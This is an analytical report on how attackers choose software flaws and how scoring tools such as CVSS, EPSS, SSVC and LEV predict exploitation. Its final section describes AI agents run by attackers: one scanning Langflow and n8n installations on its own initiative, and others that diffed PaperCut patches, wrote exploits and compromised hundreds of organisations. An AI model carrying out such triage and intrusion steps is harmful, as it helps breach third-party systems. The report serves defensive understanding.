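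**Flaw type.** The type of mistake in the code affects how hard an exploit is to write, how reliably it works and what the attacker gets. Sabottke's sample included 1,918 information disclosure flaws, the largest category, but attackers had exploited only four of them. They had exploited 66 of the 1,249 flaws that allowed code execution.

Finer categories are harder to interpret. *Measuring the Exploitation of Weaknesses in the Wild* (Mell, Bojanova and Galhardo, 2024) calculates, for each of 130 types of flaw, the probability that attackers would exploit at least one flaw of that type in any 30-day period. Exploitation was always practically certain for only ten types. However, these probabilities come from EPSS scores rather than observed attacks, and a type's result depends heavily on how many flaws it contains. Cross-site scripting, a way of planting code in other people's web pages,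 is always practically certain to be exploited by this measure, but it has over 25,000 CVEs, so a very small chance for each would be enough to produce that result.

Public exploit code lowers D because an attacker can start from someone else's work. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploit code for 3,164 of 75,807 CVEs over six years, or about 4 percent. Half of it appeared within two days, but some came much later, which raised the average to 91 days.

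Kenna Security found that, among flaws published from 2017 to 2020, 6.5 percent had public exploit code, attackers exploited 3.7 percent, and 1.3 percent were in both groups. So attackers exploited about 20 percent of the flaws with public code and about 2.6 percent of the rest. Still, roughly two thirds of the exploited flaws had no public code, so attackers can exploit flaws without it. Public code seems to make attacks more widespread, because exploited flaws with code saw nearly 15 times as much activity as those without, across six times as many organisations.

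Public exploit code helps attackers only if it works, though. *VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report Separates Real-World Exploitation Activity from Theoretical Vulnerability Risk* (Bettini, 2026) reports that VulnCheck tracked exploits for 10,480 CVEs from 2025, and that AI tools had produced many of these exploits, including some that didn't work. VulnCheck counted 422 of the 2025 flaws as exploited. Even if all 422 had public code, attackers had used only 4 percent of the flaws with code, compared with 16.5 percent in the 2019 paper. The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the 2025 flaws had less time to attract attacks and the two figures are based on different kinds of evidence.

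**Public attention.** Talk about a flaw might slightly reduce D by helping attackers notice the flaw. Sabottke and colleagues collected tweets that mentioned CVE numbers. Of the 24 flaws with more than 1,000 tweets, attackers had exploited 11, or 46 percent. But close to half of all the exploited flaws had fewer than 50 tweets. Jacobs and colleagues found that flaws with more web references in their CVE records were also more likely to be exploited. By their formula, the odds of exploitation are more than five times as high for a flaw with ten references as for a flaw with one.

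### Causes and mere companions

A feature of a flaw causes the attacker's choice if changing that feature alone would change what the attacker does. Other features are only correlated with exploitation. Both kinds can predict exploitation equally well today, but if costs change, a feature that is only correlated may stop predicting it, because whatever linked that feature to the attacks may have changed too.

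Public attention to a flaw seems mostly to accompany exploitation rather than cause it. The word "patch" in tweets was associated with real attacks because people often post to tell others to update after someone has detected an attack. Reference lists also grow as people write about a flaw, so a long list can be a result of attacks. Similarly, the correlation between memory corruption and exploitation doesn't show that attackers prefer these flaws. Attackers exploited 11.7 percent of them, three times the overall share, but the effect disappears after controlling for vendor, exploit code and the other features.

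A vendor's name is partly a proxy for N. It also reflects how much practice attackers have had with the vendor's products, and more practice lowers D. Finally, it reflects how closely security firms monitor those products, which affects only the count.

Public exploit code is the hardest to classify. Kenna Security found that exploitation came 98 days earlier on average when the code was released before the patch than when it was released afterwards. An earlier volume of its research had raised the possibility that early code helps defenders because they patch sooner or security firms detect attacks sooner. In the seventh volume, organisations instead fixed the flaws about ten days later on average when the code came first, and detection signatures also tended to arrive more slowly. Kenna Security concludes that early code helps attackers and that it has ruled out every other explanation.

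It seems likely that public code speeds up and widens exploitation, but the 98 days probably overstate its effect. The analysts didn't assign code to flaws at random, and researchers may be quicker to write code for flaws that are easy to exploit, found in popular software or already under attack. Any of these traits would bring attacks forward even if nobody published code. Kenna Security also sells the kind of prioritisation its report recommends. Allodi and colleagues cite an earlier study, by Mitra and Ransbotham, in which untimely disclosure did not seem to increase the volume of attacks.

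The two Internet Explorer flaws may be better evidence about cost. Both were in the same version of the browser and gave attackers much the same control, so N and v barely differed, and the second exploit should have been a waste of effort. Attackers used it anyway when it cost almost nothing. One pair of flaws can't show how often this would happen, but it suggests that D was deterring attackers.

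If exploits became cheaper to write, public code and low complexity should predict exploitation less well, because fewer flaws would have a high D for them to reduce. Reach and the value of a target should still matter. The vendor effect would weaken as attackers' experience came to matter less, but the part that comes from the number of installed machines would remain. In the model by Allodi and colleagues, an attacker whose development costs fall to zero could use any flaw at any time, however little it adds. Older security models assumed roughly this of every attacker. The rule at the start of this section still includes running costs, so even with D at zero, an attacker would pass over any flaw for which s·v is less than r.

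## How prioritization models predict exploitation

A defender can't see how much money and effort an exploit would take, or what the attacker expects to gain from it. Public information gives only hints, such as whether anyone has published exploit code, who makes the product and whether an attack needs a password. The common tools for ranking flaws use different hints and measure different things.

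| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | An analyst's answers about how an attack works and what it damages | A severity score from 0 to 10 |
| Known-exploited list | Evidence of a past attack | Listed or not, with the date of listing |
| SSVC | Four judgments about the flaw and the organisation | One of four recommended actions |
| EPSS | More than a thousand facts about the flaw, refreshed daily | The probability of exploitation activity in the next 30 days |
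| LEV | The flaw's past EPSS scores | The probability that someone has already observed exploitation |

### Severity scores, lists and a decision tree

To give a flaw a CVSS base score, an analyst records whether an attack works over the network, how complicated it is, whether it needs an account or a click from the victim, and how badly it harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. A fixed formula turns these answers into the score, which doesn't change when someone publishes an exploit. CVSS has optional metrics that account for published exploits and an organisation's own circumstances, but public databases normally supply only the base score.

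Severity scores run from 0 to 10 with one decimal place, so there are at most 101 possible scores and many flaws tie. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) reconstructed the scores that about 38,000 flaws published between March and December 2025 had 30 days after publication. A defender with time for 5 percent of them could have handled 1,919. Only 241 flaws scored above 9.8, and 3,743 scored exactly 9.8, so the defender would have had to choose the other 1,678 from that tied group using something other than severity.

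A CVSS score also depends on who assigned it. One flaw in the same data had a score of 9.9 from an outside provider a week after publication. Three weeks later, the US National Vulnerability Database had published its own score of 8.8, and the flaw dropped off the CVSS shortlist. CISA later added it to the KEV list.

A known-exploited list is strong evidence that the flaws on it have been exploited, but it gives no evidence about other flaws. Flaws typically stay on the list permanently, so a listing from 2021 doesn't show that attacks are continuing. Beardsley, who formerly headed the CISA section that ran the KEV list, concludes in *KEVology* that no single metric is enough for setting priorities.

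SSVC, short for Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, replaces the score with a decision tree. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe the version that CISA built for governments and operators of critical infrastructure. It asks four questions:

- Is there no evidence of exploitation, a public proof of concept, or active exploitation?
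- Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the software, or of the information in it?
- Can an attacker automate the early steps of the attack?
- How much would an attack hurt the organisation's essential work and the public's well-being?

The answers lead to one of four labels. "Track" and "Track*" mean patching on the normal schedule, "Attend" means patching sooner, and "Act" means patching as soon as possible. The last question, about the impact on the organisation and the public, can move a flaw from the highest priority to the lowest. Koscinski's team applied the tree to 13 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. All 13 got the highest priority when the team assumed a high impact, but five got the lowest when it assumed a low one.

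Versions of the SSVC decision tree differ. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) lists system exposure as a common factor, although it isn't one of CISA's four questions. A person has to make these judgments, which is slow for thousands of flaws. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* suggests using EPSS scores as one input to the decision.

### What EPSS predicts, and from what

The outcome a machine-learning model is trained to predict is called its label. The EPSS label is exploitation activity recorded by sensors. For each CVE, data partners report daily whether their equipment detected any attempt to exploit the flaw, including failed attempts. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) trained version 3 on 6.4 million observations of exploitation activity across 12,243 CVEs. By 2026 the number of CVEs with observed activity had passed 18,000, according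 to Empirical Security's *Empirical Foundation*.

Most of these sensors sit at the edge of company networks, so they detect few attacks on cars, medical devices or industrial equipment. They also can't distinguish a researcher's test from a criminal's attack, though tests probably make up a small part of the activity, according to the 2023 paper.

The first version of EPSS predicted whether a flaw would be exploited within 12 months of publication. Users found a year too long to be practical because they were deciding what to patch in the next cycle. Since version 2, each score has covered the 30 days after it was issued.

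Version 1, which Jacobs and colleagues described in 2019, was a logistic regression small enough for a spreadsheet. Each of 16 features adds a fixed amount to a total z or subtracts one from it, and the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The total starts at −6.18, which by itself gives a 0.2 percent probability of exploitation. For example, a flaw in a Microsoft product (+2.44) might let an attacker run code (+0.57) remotely (+0.23), and have published exploit code (+1.50) and five references in its CVE record (+1.81). Its total would be 0.37, which gives a probability of 59 percent. Without the published exploit code, the probability would be 24 percent. If Apple had made the product (−1.92 instead of +2.44), the probability would be 1.8 percent even with the exploit code.

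This formula adds 1.50 for published exploit code, whatever the product. But exploit code probably matters less for a flaw that needs physical access to a machine than for a flaw in a web server. Version 2 therefore switched to boosted decision trees, using a program called XGBoost. A decision tree sorts flaws through a series of questions, such as whether exploit code exists and, if so, whether the attack works remotely, and gives each final group a value. Boosting builds one tree, then adds others one at a time, each built to reduce the errors that remain. Version 3 used 65 rounds of boosting, with trees up to 20 levels deep. The researchers also tried a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, but it did slightly worse.

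The change had drawbacks. Anyone could use the version 1 formula on a flaw that had no CVE, but the central model scores only published CVEs. Boosted trees are also harder to explain than a list of 16 numbers.

Version 3 used 1,477 features, more than a thousand of which record the vendor. Others cover the type of flaw, phrases in its description, its CVSS components, its age, mentions on Twitter, and whether exploit code appears in any of three public collections. The exploit code features contributed most to the scores as a group, but the most influential single feature was the number of references in the CVE record.

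The EPSS developers deliberately exclude the sensors' record of recent attacks on a flaw from the model's inputs, although the model is trained to predict that record. According to the EPSS documentation, which Mell and Spring reproduce, the developers tried including it. Sensors can show that a flaw is under attack but never that it isn't, and the model treated a lack of records as a lack of attacks. It gave low scores to every flaw without recorded activity, which made it useless as an early warning. The exclusion isn't complete, because version 3 did include membership of CISA's list as a feature. But a flaw that is plainly under attack can still have a modest EPSS score, and the documentation tells users to trust the evidence of attacks over the score in such cases.

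New EPSS scores come out every day, and a flaw's score can change quickly. The flaw whose CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8 had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 at 30 days. CISA listed it about seven weeks later. Each score is a probability and comes with a percentile, and the two are easy to confuse. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) gives the example of a flaw with a score of 0.00018 and a percentile of about 0.045. The estimated chance that attackers would try to exploit it in the next month was 0.018 percent, and about 4.5 percent of CVEs had the same score or a lower one.

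A probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that attackers go on to exploit about 10 percent of the flaws that get a score of 0.10. In a test on December 2022 data, EPSS version 3's forecasts matched the observed rates closely. In the 2023 paper, its Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. Low Brier scores are easy to get when events are rare. About 4.2 percent of CVEs had exploitation activity that month, so giving every flaw a score of 0.042 would have produced a Brier score of 0.040. EPSS's score was about 60 percent lower.

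Calibrated scores can be combined. If a server has ten flaws with a score of 0.05 each, the chance that at least one sees exploitation activity within 30 days is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, provided that the flaws are exploited independently of one another.

### Coverage, efficiency and the precision-recall curve

Suppose a company has 1,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 40 of them in the next 30 days. A rule flags 100 flaws, including 30 of those 40. The rule's efficiency, also called precision, is 30/100, or 30 percent. Its coverage, also called recall, is 30/40, or 75 percent. A stricter rule might flag only 20 flaws, 16 of them among the 40, which raises efficiency to 80 percent but lowers coverage to 40 percent. A small team may prefer the stricter rule, while a bank with a large security staff may prefer the looser one.

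When Jacobs introduced version 4 of EPSS, he showed that it could catch about three quarters of exploited CVEs, roughly as many as the "CVSS 7 or more" rule, by flagging 6 percent of all CVEs instead of half. Of the CVEs that EPSS flagged, 47 percent were exploited, compared with 6 percent under the CVSS rule.

The 2023 paper applied the same measures to simpler rules. In December 2022, patching only the flaws on CISA's list would have had an efficiency of 53.2 percent and a coverage of 5.9 percent. Patching only the flaws with a module in Metasploit, the testing toolkit, would have done better on both measures, at 60.5 and 14.9 percent. But the test counted only activity seen by the EPSS partners' sensors, and for more than a third of the flaws on CISA's list, those sensors have never recorded an attack. The result reflects how little the two sources overlap more than it reflects the quality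 of the list.

Each threshold gives a pair of coverage and efficiency values. Plotting these pairs gives a precision-recall curve, and the area under it summarises the whole ranking as a number between 0 and 1. The area is often calculated by averaging the efficiency at the rank of each exploited flaw. If a model ranks ten flaws and the two exploited ones come first and fourth, the efficiencies are 1/1 and 2/4, and their average is 0.75. If the two had come first and second, the area would be 1.

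A random ranking scores about the base rate, which is why Empirical Security reports about 0.025 for a random guess in its test of version 5. Accuracy would be useless here because a model that predicted that no flaw would be exploited would be right about 97.5 percent of the time.

| Ranking | Released | Main change | Area, December 2022 test | Area, May 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | | | about 0.04 | about 0.025 |
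| CVSS version 3 | | | 0.051 | |
| EPSS version 1 | April 2021 | Logistic regression | 0.300 | |
| EPSS version 2 | February 2022 | Boosted trees, 30-day window | 0.429 | |
| EPSS version 3 | March 2023 | More data partners and features | 0.779 | |
| EPSS version 4 | March 2025 | Malware and endpoint detections | | 0.514 |
| EPSS version 5 | June 2026 | Better modelling and calibration | | 0.633 |

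In the 2022 test, CVSS was barely better than chance at ranking flaws by exploitation. The test slightly disadvantaged EPSS version 1, which predicted a whole year of activity. EPSS version 5 scored 23 percent higher than version 4 and closed about a quarter of the gap between version 4 and a perfect ranking. Both scores come from data for one day, 4 May 2026, so they don't show how much the advantage varies from month to month.

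The table's results for versions 3 and 5 come from tests that can't be compared, so they don't show that version 5 is worse. A rule that catches 80 percent of exploited flaws and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others would have an efficiency of 64 percent at a base rate of 4.2 percent, as in December 2022. At a base rate of 2.5 percent, the same rule's efficiency would be 51 percent, because there would be fewer exploited flaws to find and about as many false alarms. The label had also changed by 2026, because version 4 counted more kinds of activity as exploitation.

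### LEV: combining past forecasts

EPSS looks ahead. In 2025 Mell and Spring proposed a measure that looks back, which they called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, or LEV. Mell did the work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Spring works at CISA. LEV estimates the probability that someone has already observed exploitation of a flaw, using only its old EPSS scores:

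LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁w₁)(1 − p₂w₂)…(1 − pₙwₙ)

The formula divides the time since the flaw's first EPSS score into 30-day windows. pᵢ is the EPSS score on the first day of window i. The weight wᵢ is 1 for a full window, and for an unfinished last window it is the number of days so far divided by 30. Each bracket is the chance that nobody observed exploitation in that window. The product of the brackets is the chance that nobody ever did, and 1 minus that product is the chance that somebody did.

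Suppose a flaw scored 0.10 in its first window and 0.20 in its second, and is now 15 days into a third window that began at 0.10. The bracketed terms are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, and their product is 0.684, so LEV is about 0.32. LEV can become high over many windows even if every score is low. Mell and Spring give the example of a WordPress plugin flaw whose EPSS score never rose above 0.16 in any window, but whose LEV after 20 windows was 0.70.

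A variant, LEV2, divides each daily score by 30 and multiplies over every day, so it responds faster when scores change. Mell and Spring did not compare the two methods' accuracy.

The formula has "≥" because EPSS does not take recorded attacks into account. Mell and Spring argue that a flaw attackers have already used is more likely to be used again, so its EPSS scores are too low, and so is the probability the formula gives.

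LEV can overstate how many flaws have been exploited because its formula treats each 30-day window as a new chance of a first attack. EPSS predicts any activity in that window, including repeat attacks on a flaw that has been exploited for years. If 100 flaws look identical to the model, and attackers use the same five every month and never touch the other 95, a calibrated model would give each flaw a score of 0.05 every month. After 20 months, LEV would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, for each flaw, which implies 64 exploited flaws when there were only five.

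Mell and Spring warn that LEV could amplify errors if it wrongly assumes that the windows are independent. Their results suggest that it overestimates exploitation. When they applied it to all 273,979 CVEs in January 2025, it implied that exploitation had been observed for 39,925 of them, or 14.6 percent. That is more than twice the number in Empirical Security's data a year later. Unnoticed attacks can't explain the difference, because LEV estimates only observed exploitation. Mell and Spring attribute part of the error to early EPSS versions and missing scores, and when they used only flaws published since version 3, the share was 1.5 percent. They lacked the data on first attacks needed to test LEV directly, and asked companies to provide some.

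LEV is also poor at identifying which individual flaws have been exploited. Even when Mell and Spring counted every flaw with a LEV above 0.1 as likely exploited, they caught less than 60 percent of the flaws on CISA's list. They propose using LEV as a supplement by taking the highest of three values for each flaw: its EPSS score, its LEV, and 1 if it is on a known-exploited list.

### Do the scores agree, and does EPSS give a warning?

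Koscinski and her co-authors compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws from Microsoft's monthly "Patch Tuesday" disclosures between April and July 2024. The systems were CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and the Exploitability Index, a neural network that estimates exploitation from a flaw's description and the product's history. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. The researchers also sorted the scores into bins and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement between two raters and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The values ranged from −0.01 to 0.03.

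The kappa values exaggerate the disagreement. To compare CVSS with EPSS, the researchers split each scale into ten equal bins. Because exploitation is rare, a well-calibrated probability is nearly always below 0.1, so most EPSS scores fell in the bottom bin, while more than half of the CVSS scores fell in the top three. The two systems could rank the flaws in the same order and still get a kappa near 0. Measures that compare only the order showed a weak to moderate relationship between CVSS and EPSS. Some disagreement is also expected because CVSS measures severity and EPSS estimates the likelihood of exploitation.

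Thirteen of the 600 flaws were on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. CVSS gave 12 of them a score of 7 or more, while EPSS gave nine a score below 0.1 and had no score for three. Koscinski's team counts this against EPSS, but a defender who followed CVSS would have had to treat more than half of the 600 flaws as urgent to catch those 12. The result for SSVC is little evidence that it predicts exploitation, because the researchers used CISA's list to answer SSVC's question about exploitation.

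Their second test covered only EPSS. They looked up the score of each of the 1,226 flaws on CISA's list on the first day of every month, from May 2021 until CISA listed it. Only 19.9 percent reached 0.5 in that time, and 22.4 percent (275 flaws) had no score before they were listed. The researchers conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor of exploitation.

One answer is that EPSS can't score a flaw before it has a CVE, and attackers exploit many of the flaws on CISA's list before or just after publication. Martinuz and Ceravolo's data support this. Of the flaws published between March and December 2025, CISA had listed 70 within a week of publication and 92 within 30 days, but it listed only 40 more over the following 180 days. Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026) puts the typical gap between publication and listing at about nine days for flaws published since 2022. Koscinski's team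 also used monthly snapshots, so it would have counted a flaw published on the 3rd and listed on the 25th as unscored, even though the flaw would have had about three weeks of daily scores.

This probably explains most of the 22.4 percent, but EPSS still gave defenders no warning about those flaws. It also doesn't explain why most of the scored flaws never reached 0.5. Excluding the 275 unscored flaws raises the share that ever reached 0.5 only from 20 to 26 percent.

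Another answer is that CISA's list and EPSS track different things. CISA staff check the evidence and list a flaw once, while EPSS forecasts what sensors will record in a particular month. The Cyentia Institute, which helped build EPSS, says that flaws on the list with low EPSS scores are more likely to require local access or an account, or to lack published exploit code. Sensors at the edge of a network rarely see attacks of that kind. A low score can therefore correctly forecast what the sensors will record and still be a bad guide to whether attackers will use the flaw. CERT/CC had already argued that clearly labeling what the model's probabilities refer to is critically important because outsiders can't inspect it.

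EPSS partners had never recorded activity on 37 percent of the flaws on CISA's list in 2024. If the same share applies to the 1,226 flaws, and none of those are among the 275 unscored ones, EPSS could fairly have been expected to predict roughly 500. It gave 244 flaws a score of 0.5 or more before CISA listed them. So even on assumptions that favour EPSS, the two answers together don't explain why about half of the flaws it could have predicted never reached 0.5 before listing.

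But 0.5 is a high threshold. Version 3 balanced coverage and efficiency best at 0.36, and it matched the coverage of the CVSS rule at 0.088. A calibrated model will also give low scores to many flaws that attackers later exploit, because so many flaws have low scores. If 100,000 flaws each have a 1 percent chance of being exploited, attackers will exploit about 1,000 of them, and no score could have picked them out. Many of the scores in Koscinski's test also came from versions 1 and 2, which were much less accurate.

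Barracuda reviewed the full score history of flaws on CISA's list and found that EPSS moved before the listing in only 17 to 24 percent of cases, depending on the period. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* makes a similar criticism, though Nucleus sells a competing threat rating. Even these figures may overstate how often EPSS moves before exploitation starts, because attacks may have begun long before the listing.

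Martinuz and Ceravolo's test is fairer to both systems because it compares flaws of the same age, lets each system pick the same number of them, and counts only CISA listings that came after the scores. EPSS version 4 caught 16 of the 40 flaws from 2025 that CISA listed in the following 180 days, CVSS caught 5, and a random choice would have caught about 2. CVSS could have caught at most 9, even with the best choice among the flaws tied at 9.8. CISA later listed only 11 of the flaws published in the first three months of 2026. CVSS caught 4 of them and EPSS caught 3, but breaking the ties differently could have put either one ahead.

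In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were on neither shortlist. Combining the tools may help. In *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025) tested a rule on 28,377 CVEs published over 13 months. The rule selects flaws that have a CVSS score of at least 7 and are either on CISA's list or have an EPSS score of at least 0.088. It caught 85.6 percent of the flaws that security vendors reported as exploited and cut the urgent workload by about 95 percent. However, Martinuz and Ceravolo point out that the study took its EPSS scores and its copy of CISA's list from a single date. If CISA listed some flaws because of the same attacks that the vendors reported, the rule was using some of the results it was meant to predict, and a defender using it in real time would catch fewer flaws.

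## How AI systems select flaws and targets

EPSS ranks flaws from public facts, without interacting with real machines. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and act on the results, can read the same facts, but it can also count the machines that run the software, try an attack, and use the outcome to decide what to look at next. In accounts of attacks in 2026, some agents start from flaws and look for machines that have them, while others start from a machine the operator wants to enter and look for any flaw that will let them in.

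### The steps of AI triage

An agent that starts from flaws gathers disclosures and patches, judges whether each flaw can be exploited, estimates how many systems are exposed, checks whether public exploit code works, tries the exploit, and then keeps or drops the flaw. Real agents skip some of these steps and repeat others.

AI systems that select flaws draw on vendor advisories, CVE records, patches, security news and code-sharing sites such as GitHub. According to Unit 42, the threat research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, one attacker built a tool called 1DayNews that collects disclosures of remote code execution flaws from 17 sources, uses a language model to filter them for exploitability and sends alerts about those that pass. Most of the 17 sources are vendors of equipment at the edge of company networks. The model can select only from the flaws these sources disclose,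 so an easily exploited flaw in hospital software would probably never reach it.

To judge exploitability, an agent can read the flaw's description, the list of affected versions and the patch. The patch is often the most useful, because comparing the code before and after it shows what the vendor fixed. From this reading, the agent can easily miss the conditions an attack needs, such as an unusual setting, and severity scores don't reflect them either. Analysts using CVSS version 3.1 are supposed to assume that the software is already set up the way the attack requires, so a flaw that affects one installation in a thousand can still score 10.

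Estimating exposure is the easiest step to automate. Search engines such as FOFA and Netlas scan the internet and let users look up which machines run a given product. The number of installations they find can differ from the number of vulnerable machines, because owners have patched some, others have gone offline, and the search engines can't see anything behind a firewall. Blackpoint's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a security firm's analysis of files that an attacker left exposed, gives an idea of how much a target list can shrink. The attacker's main list held 4,107 addresses, and by the second day 517 targets had gone into the full attack, or about one for every eight addresses.

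The quality of public exploit code can be judged partly from the author's description, the number of people who have bookmarked it and the code itself. Some of it can't work. The attacker behind 1DayNews, for example, had copied a proof of concept for a flaw in Palo Alto Networks firewalls, but it had placeholder values where working code should have been. A model could notice this by reading the code, but not from the bookmark count alone. Knowledge Hub Media's *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find a Zero-Day Exploit* relays a finding by Google that APT45, a North Korean group, sent AI models thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test proofs of concept. Running the code against a laboratory copy of the vulnerable software is a stronger check than reading it, though it tests only the settings the tester chose.

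Attempting an attack gives an agent the best evidence of whether a target can be exploited, but an attempt can fail for many reasons. Blackpoint found a file in which the attacker's project sorted 291 failed targets by what went wrong. In 161 cases the attack reached its trigger but the expected result never appeared, in 56 the target rejected a change the attack depended on, and 12 timed out. The remaining 62 included machines that had the flaw but ran an operating system the attacker's next command wasn't written for. An agent that recorded only "failed" would have dropped targets that might have been exploitable with a small change to the attack.

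An agent decides whether to drop or keep a candidate based on this record of failures and the other candidates waiting. An agent that gives up too soon misses vulnerable systems, and one that persists too long wastes hours and makes noise that defenders can notice. AI-assisted attackers have done both. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* reports that the attacker in a campaign that reached more than 600 firewalls abandoned well-defended targets for softer ones. Amazon saw no exploitation of flaws in the firewalls, so the attacker was selecting victims rather than vulnerabilities.

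### From Langflow to n8n

Unit 42's report of July 2026 contains the best-documented case of an AI agent choosing among flaws. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai who is also the author of 1DayNews, gave the agent orders through the messaging app Telegram. The agent ran on Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that gives a language model access to a command line, and used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Unit 42 could read the agent's working notes because the agent, responding to a command, mistakenly started a file server in the operator's home directory, exposing the logs, the target lists and the passwords to the AI services.

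The recovered session dates from 7 May 2026. Unit 42 found no instructions from the operator after the initial task, so the choices that follow seem to be the agent's own.

The agent began with a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It downloaded a public exploit from GitHub, used FOFA to find 84 Langflow installations and scanned them. One ran a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it needed either an automatic login setting or the identifier of a workflow that the owner had made public, and neither was available on the target. The agent then abandoned Langflow. It wrote in its notes "Deployments small (84 alive), exploitable probably 0", followed by a plan to look for flaws on a larger scale.

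Next, the agent used FOFA to count installations across ten product families. It searched GitHub for proofs of concept for CVEs from 2026 and sorted them by stars, which users give to projects they like. It weighed the candidates by severity, number of installations and exploitability, and chose n8n, a popular program for automating office tasks. The n8n exploit had 258 stars and the flaw had a CVSS score of 10.0. The agent noted that the stars suggested the flaw was "widely exploited".

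FOFA listed 647,017 n8n installations worldwide and 25,209 in China, and the agent concentrated on the Chinese ones. It sampled about 100 of them and checked the version on roughly 40. Most did not respond, but three were running vulnerable versions. One of the three had web forms, which the attack needs, but all the forms required a login. The agent reread the exploit code only after finding this, and noted that the attack works only on a form that anyone can open. It scanned more than 50 other Chinese installations and found no open forms. The agent had not compromised any installations by the time the record ended.

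The same attacker had more success working by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that the manual attacks stole data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a network appliance, and ran commands on 11 installations of Marimo, a programming notebook. The manual attacks also targeted Apache Tomcat web servers and a Windows component for private networks. Across both kinds of campaign, the attacker tried to exploit more than 460 targets.

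The comparison is weak evidence that the human operator chose better than the agent. The agent tried two products in one session, while the operator tried four over an unknown time. The operator had also deleted a file listing the targets of one batch of attacks, so nobody knows how often the manual attempts failed. AI may also have influenced the manual choices, because 1DayNews was already using a DeepSeek model to filter disclosures.

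Unit 42 is partly right to call the agent's margin of failure narrow because only the targets' settings stopped it. The agent looked at about 100 of 25,209 installations, or 0.4 percent. It found no open forms among the 50 or so it scanned last, but even if those were a random sample and all of them answered, up to 6 percent of installations, or about 1,500 in China, could still have one. However, a skilled attacker checks for such settings before choosing a flaw, whereas the agent was late to notice this kind of obstacle twice in one session.

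Unit 42 also estimates that the agent did hundreds of hours of manual targeting work in minutes. The estimate seems generous, since an ordinary script can check the versions on 40 machines just as fast. The agent's contribution was deciding what to check next without waiting for its operator.

### What the agent's criteria imply

The agent's choice fits the rule that an exploit is profitable when s·N·v exceeds D + r·N. Public code had brought the development cost D close to zero, so the choice depended mostly on the number of reachable targets N and the chance of success s. The agent measured N with FOFA, which found 25,209 n8n installations in China and 84 Langflow installations. With 300 times as many installations, n8n was the better target unless its attack was 300 times less likely to work. The agent had no estimate of s when it chose, and learned about it only through failed attempts.

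The stars were a poor substitute because they show interest in a piece of code from people who include defenders, researchers and the merely curious. Even if the agent was right that n8n was under widespread attack, that would also have had a drawback, because owners tend to patch faster when they hear of attacks.

The published notes contain nothing about v, the value of a compromised machine. Unit 42 describes the agent's targeting as indiscriminate. By contrast, the operator's manual campaign against a government body in Malaysia lasted several days and used refined settings and measures to hide its source. In this case, at least, the human decided which victims were worth extra effort. Even that conclusion may be too simple, since Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told Cybersecurity Dive that the team did not know whether the targeting was deliberate or came from a random list of exposed services.

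Human attackers also choose flaws roughly by popularity, exposure and severity, though severity is the weakest guide to their choices. If many attackers ran agents like this one, they would probably converge on the same few well-known flaws, and EPSS would predict most of them. The agent may resemble human attackers because language models learn from text in which security professionals discuss flaws in these terms. The resemblance may also come from the attacker's tools, which included a ready-made procedure for searching FOFA that made exposure the easiest factor for the agent to measure.

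One session with one model can't show how AI agents choose in general. A stronger model might have read the n8n exploit's requirements before ranking the flaws, and might then have picked a less famous one with fewer requirements.

### PaperCut: automation after the choice

The campaign against PaperCut did far more damage, but it reveals less about how AI chooses flaws. PaperCut is print management software used by many schools and offices. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* reports that the software's maker released emergency patches on 27 August 2026 for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. GreyNoise, which runs decoy machines across the internet, tracked what happened next.

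On the afternoon of 31 August, a probably Russian-speaking attacker, starting from an empty workspace, directed AI agents to build an attack on PaperCut software. The agents used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with a DeepSeek model. They downloaded the security advisory and the software from before and after the patch, compared the two versions, searched for public exploit code, and wrote and tested their own exploits. They also built a private test network at the attacker's direction. The first break-in at a real organisation, in Australia, came just under four hours after the start. The full campaign began the next morning, and the agents entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds. By 2 September the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

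GreyNoise describes AI building and running the attack but doesn't explain how the attacker chose PaperCut. The choice needed no special insight, because the vendor had announced four days earlier that attackers were using the flaws. The same internet address had been attacking products from Palo Alto Networks, Ubiquiti, Citrix, SonicWall and Proxmox since early July. The attacker seems to go through internet-facing products as new flaws appear, though nobody has published the reasoning behind the choice of targets.

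Within the product, though, the system automated much of the target selection. Blackpoint describes how it merged several lists of addresses, removed duplicates and machines in unwanted countries, and tested whether each remaining machine was reachable and running PaperCut. Only machines that passed went on to the slower, riskier attack. This order came from experience, as the project's notes included a plan to start the next version with a lighter check after the operator interrupted a long scan. The system removed finished targets from the list, sorted failed ones by cause, and could retry them for up to 100 rounds. Blackpoint concludes that AI mainly reduced the human effort needed to run the operation, since the attack techniques were familiar.

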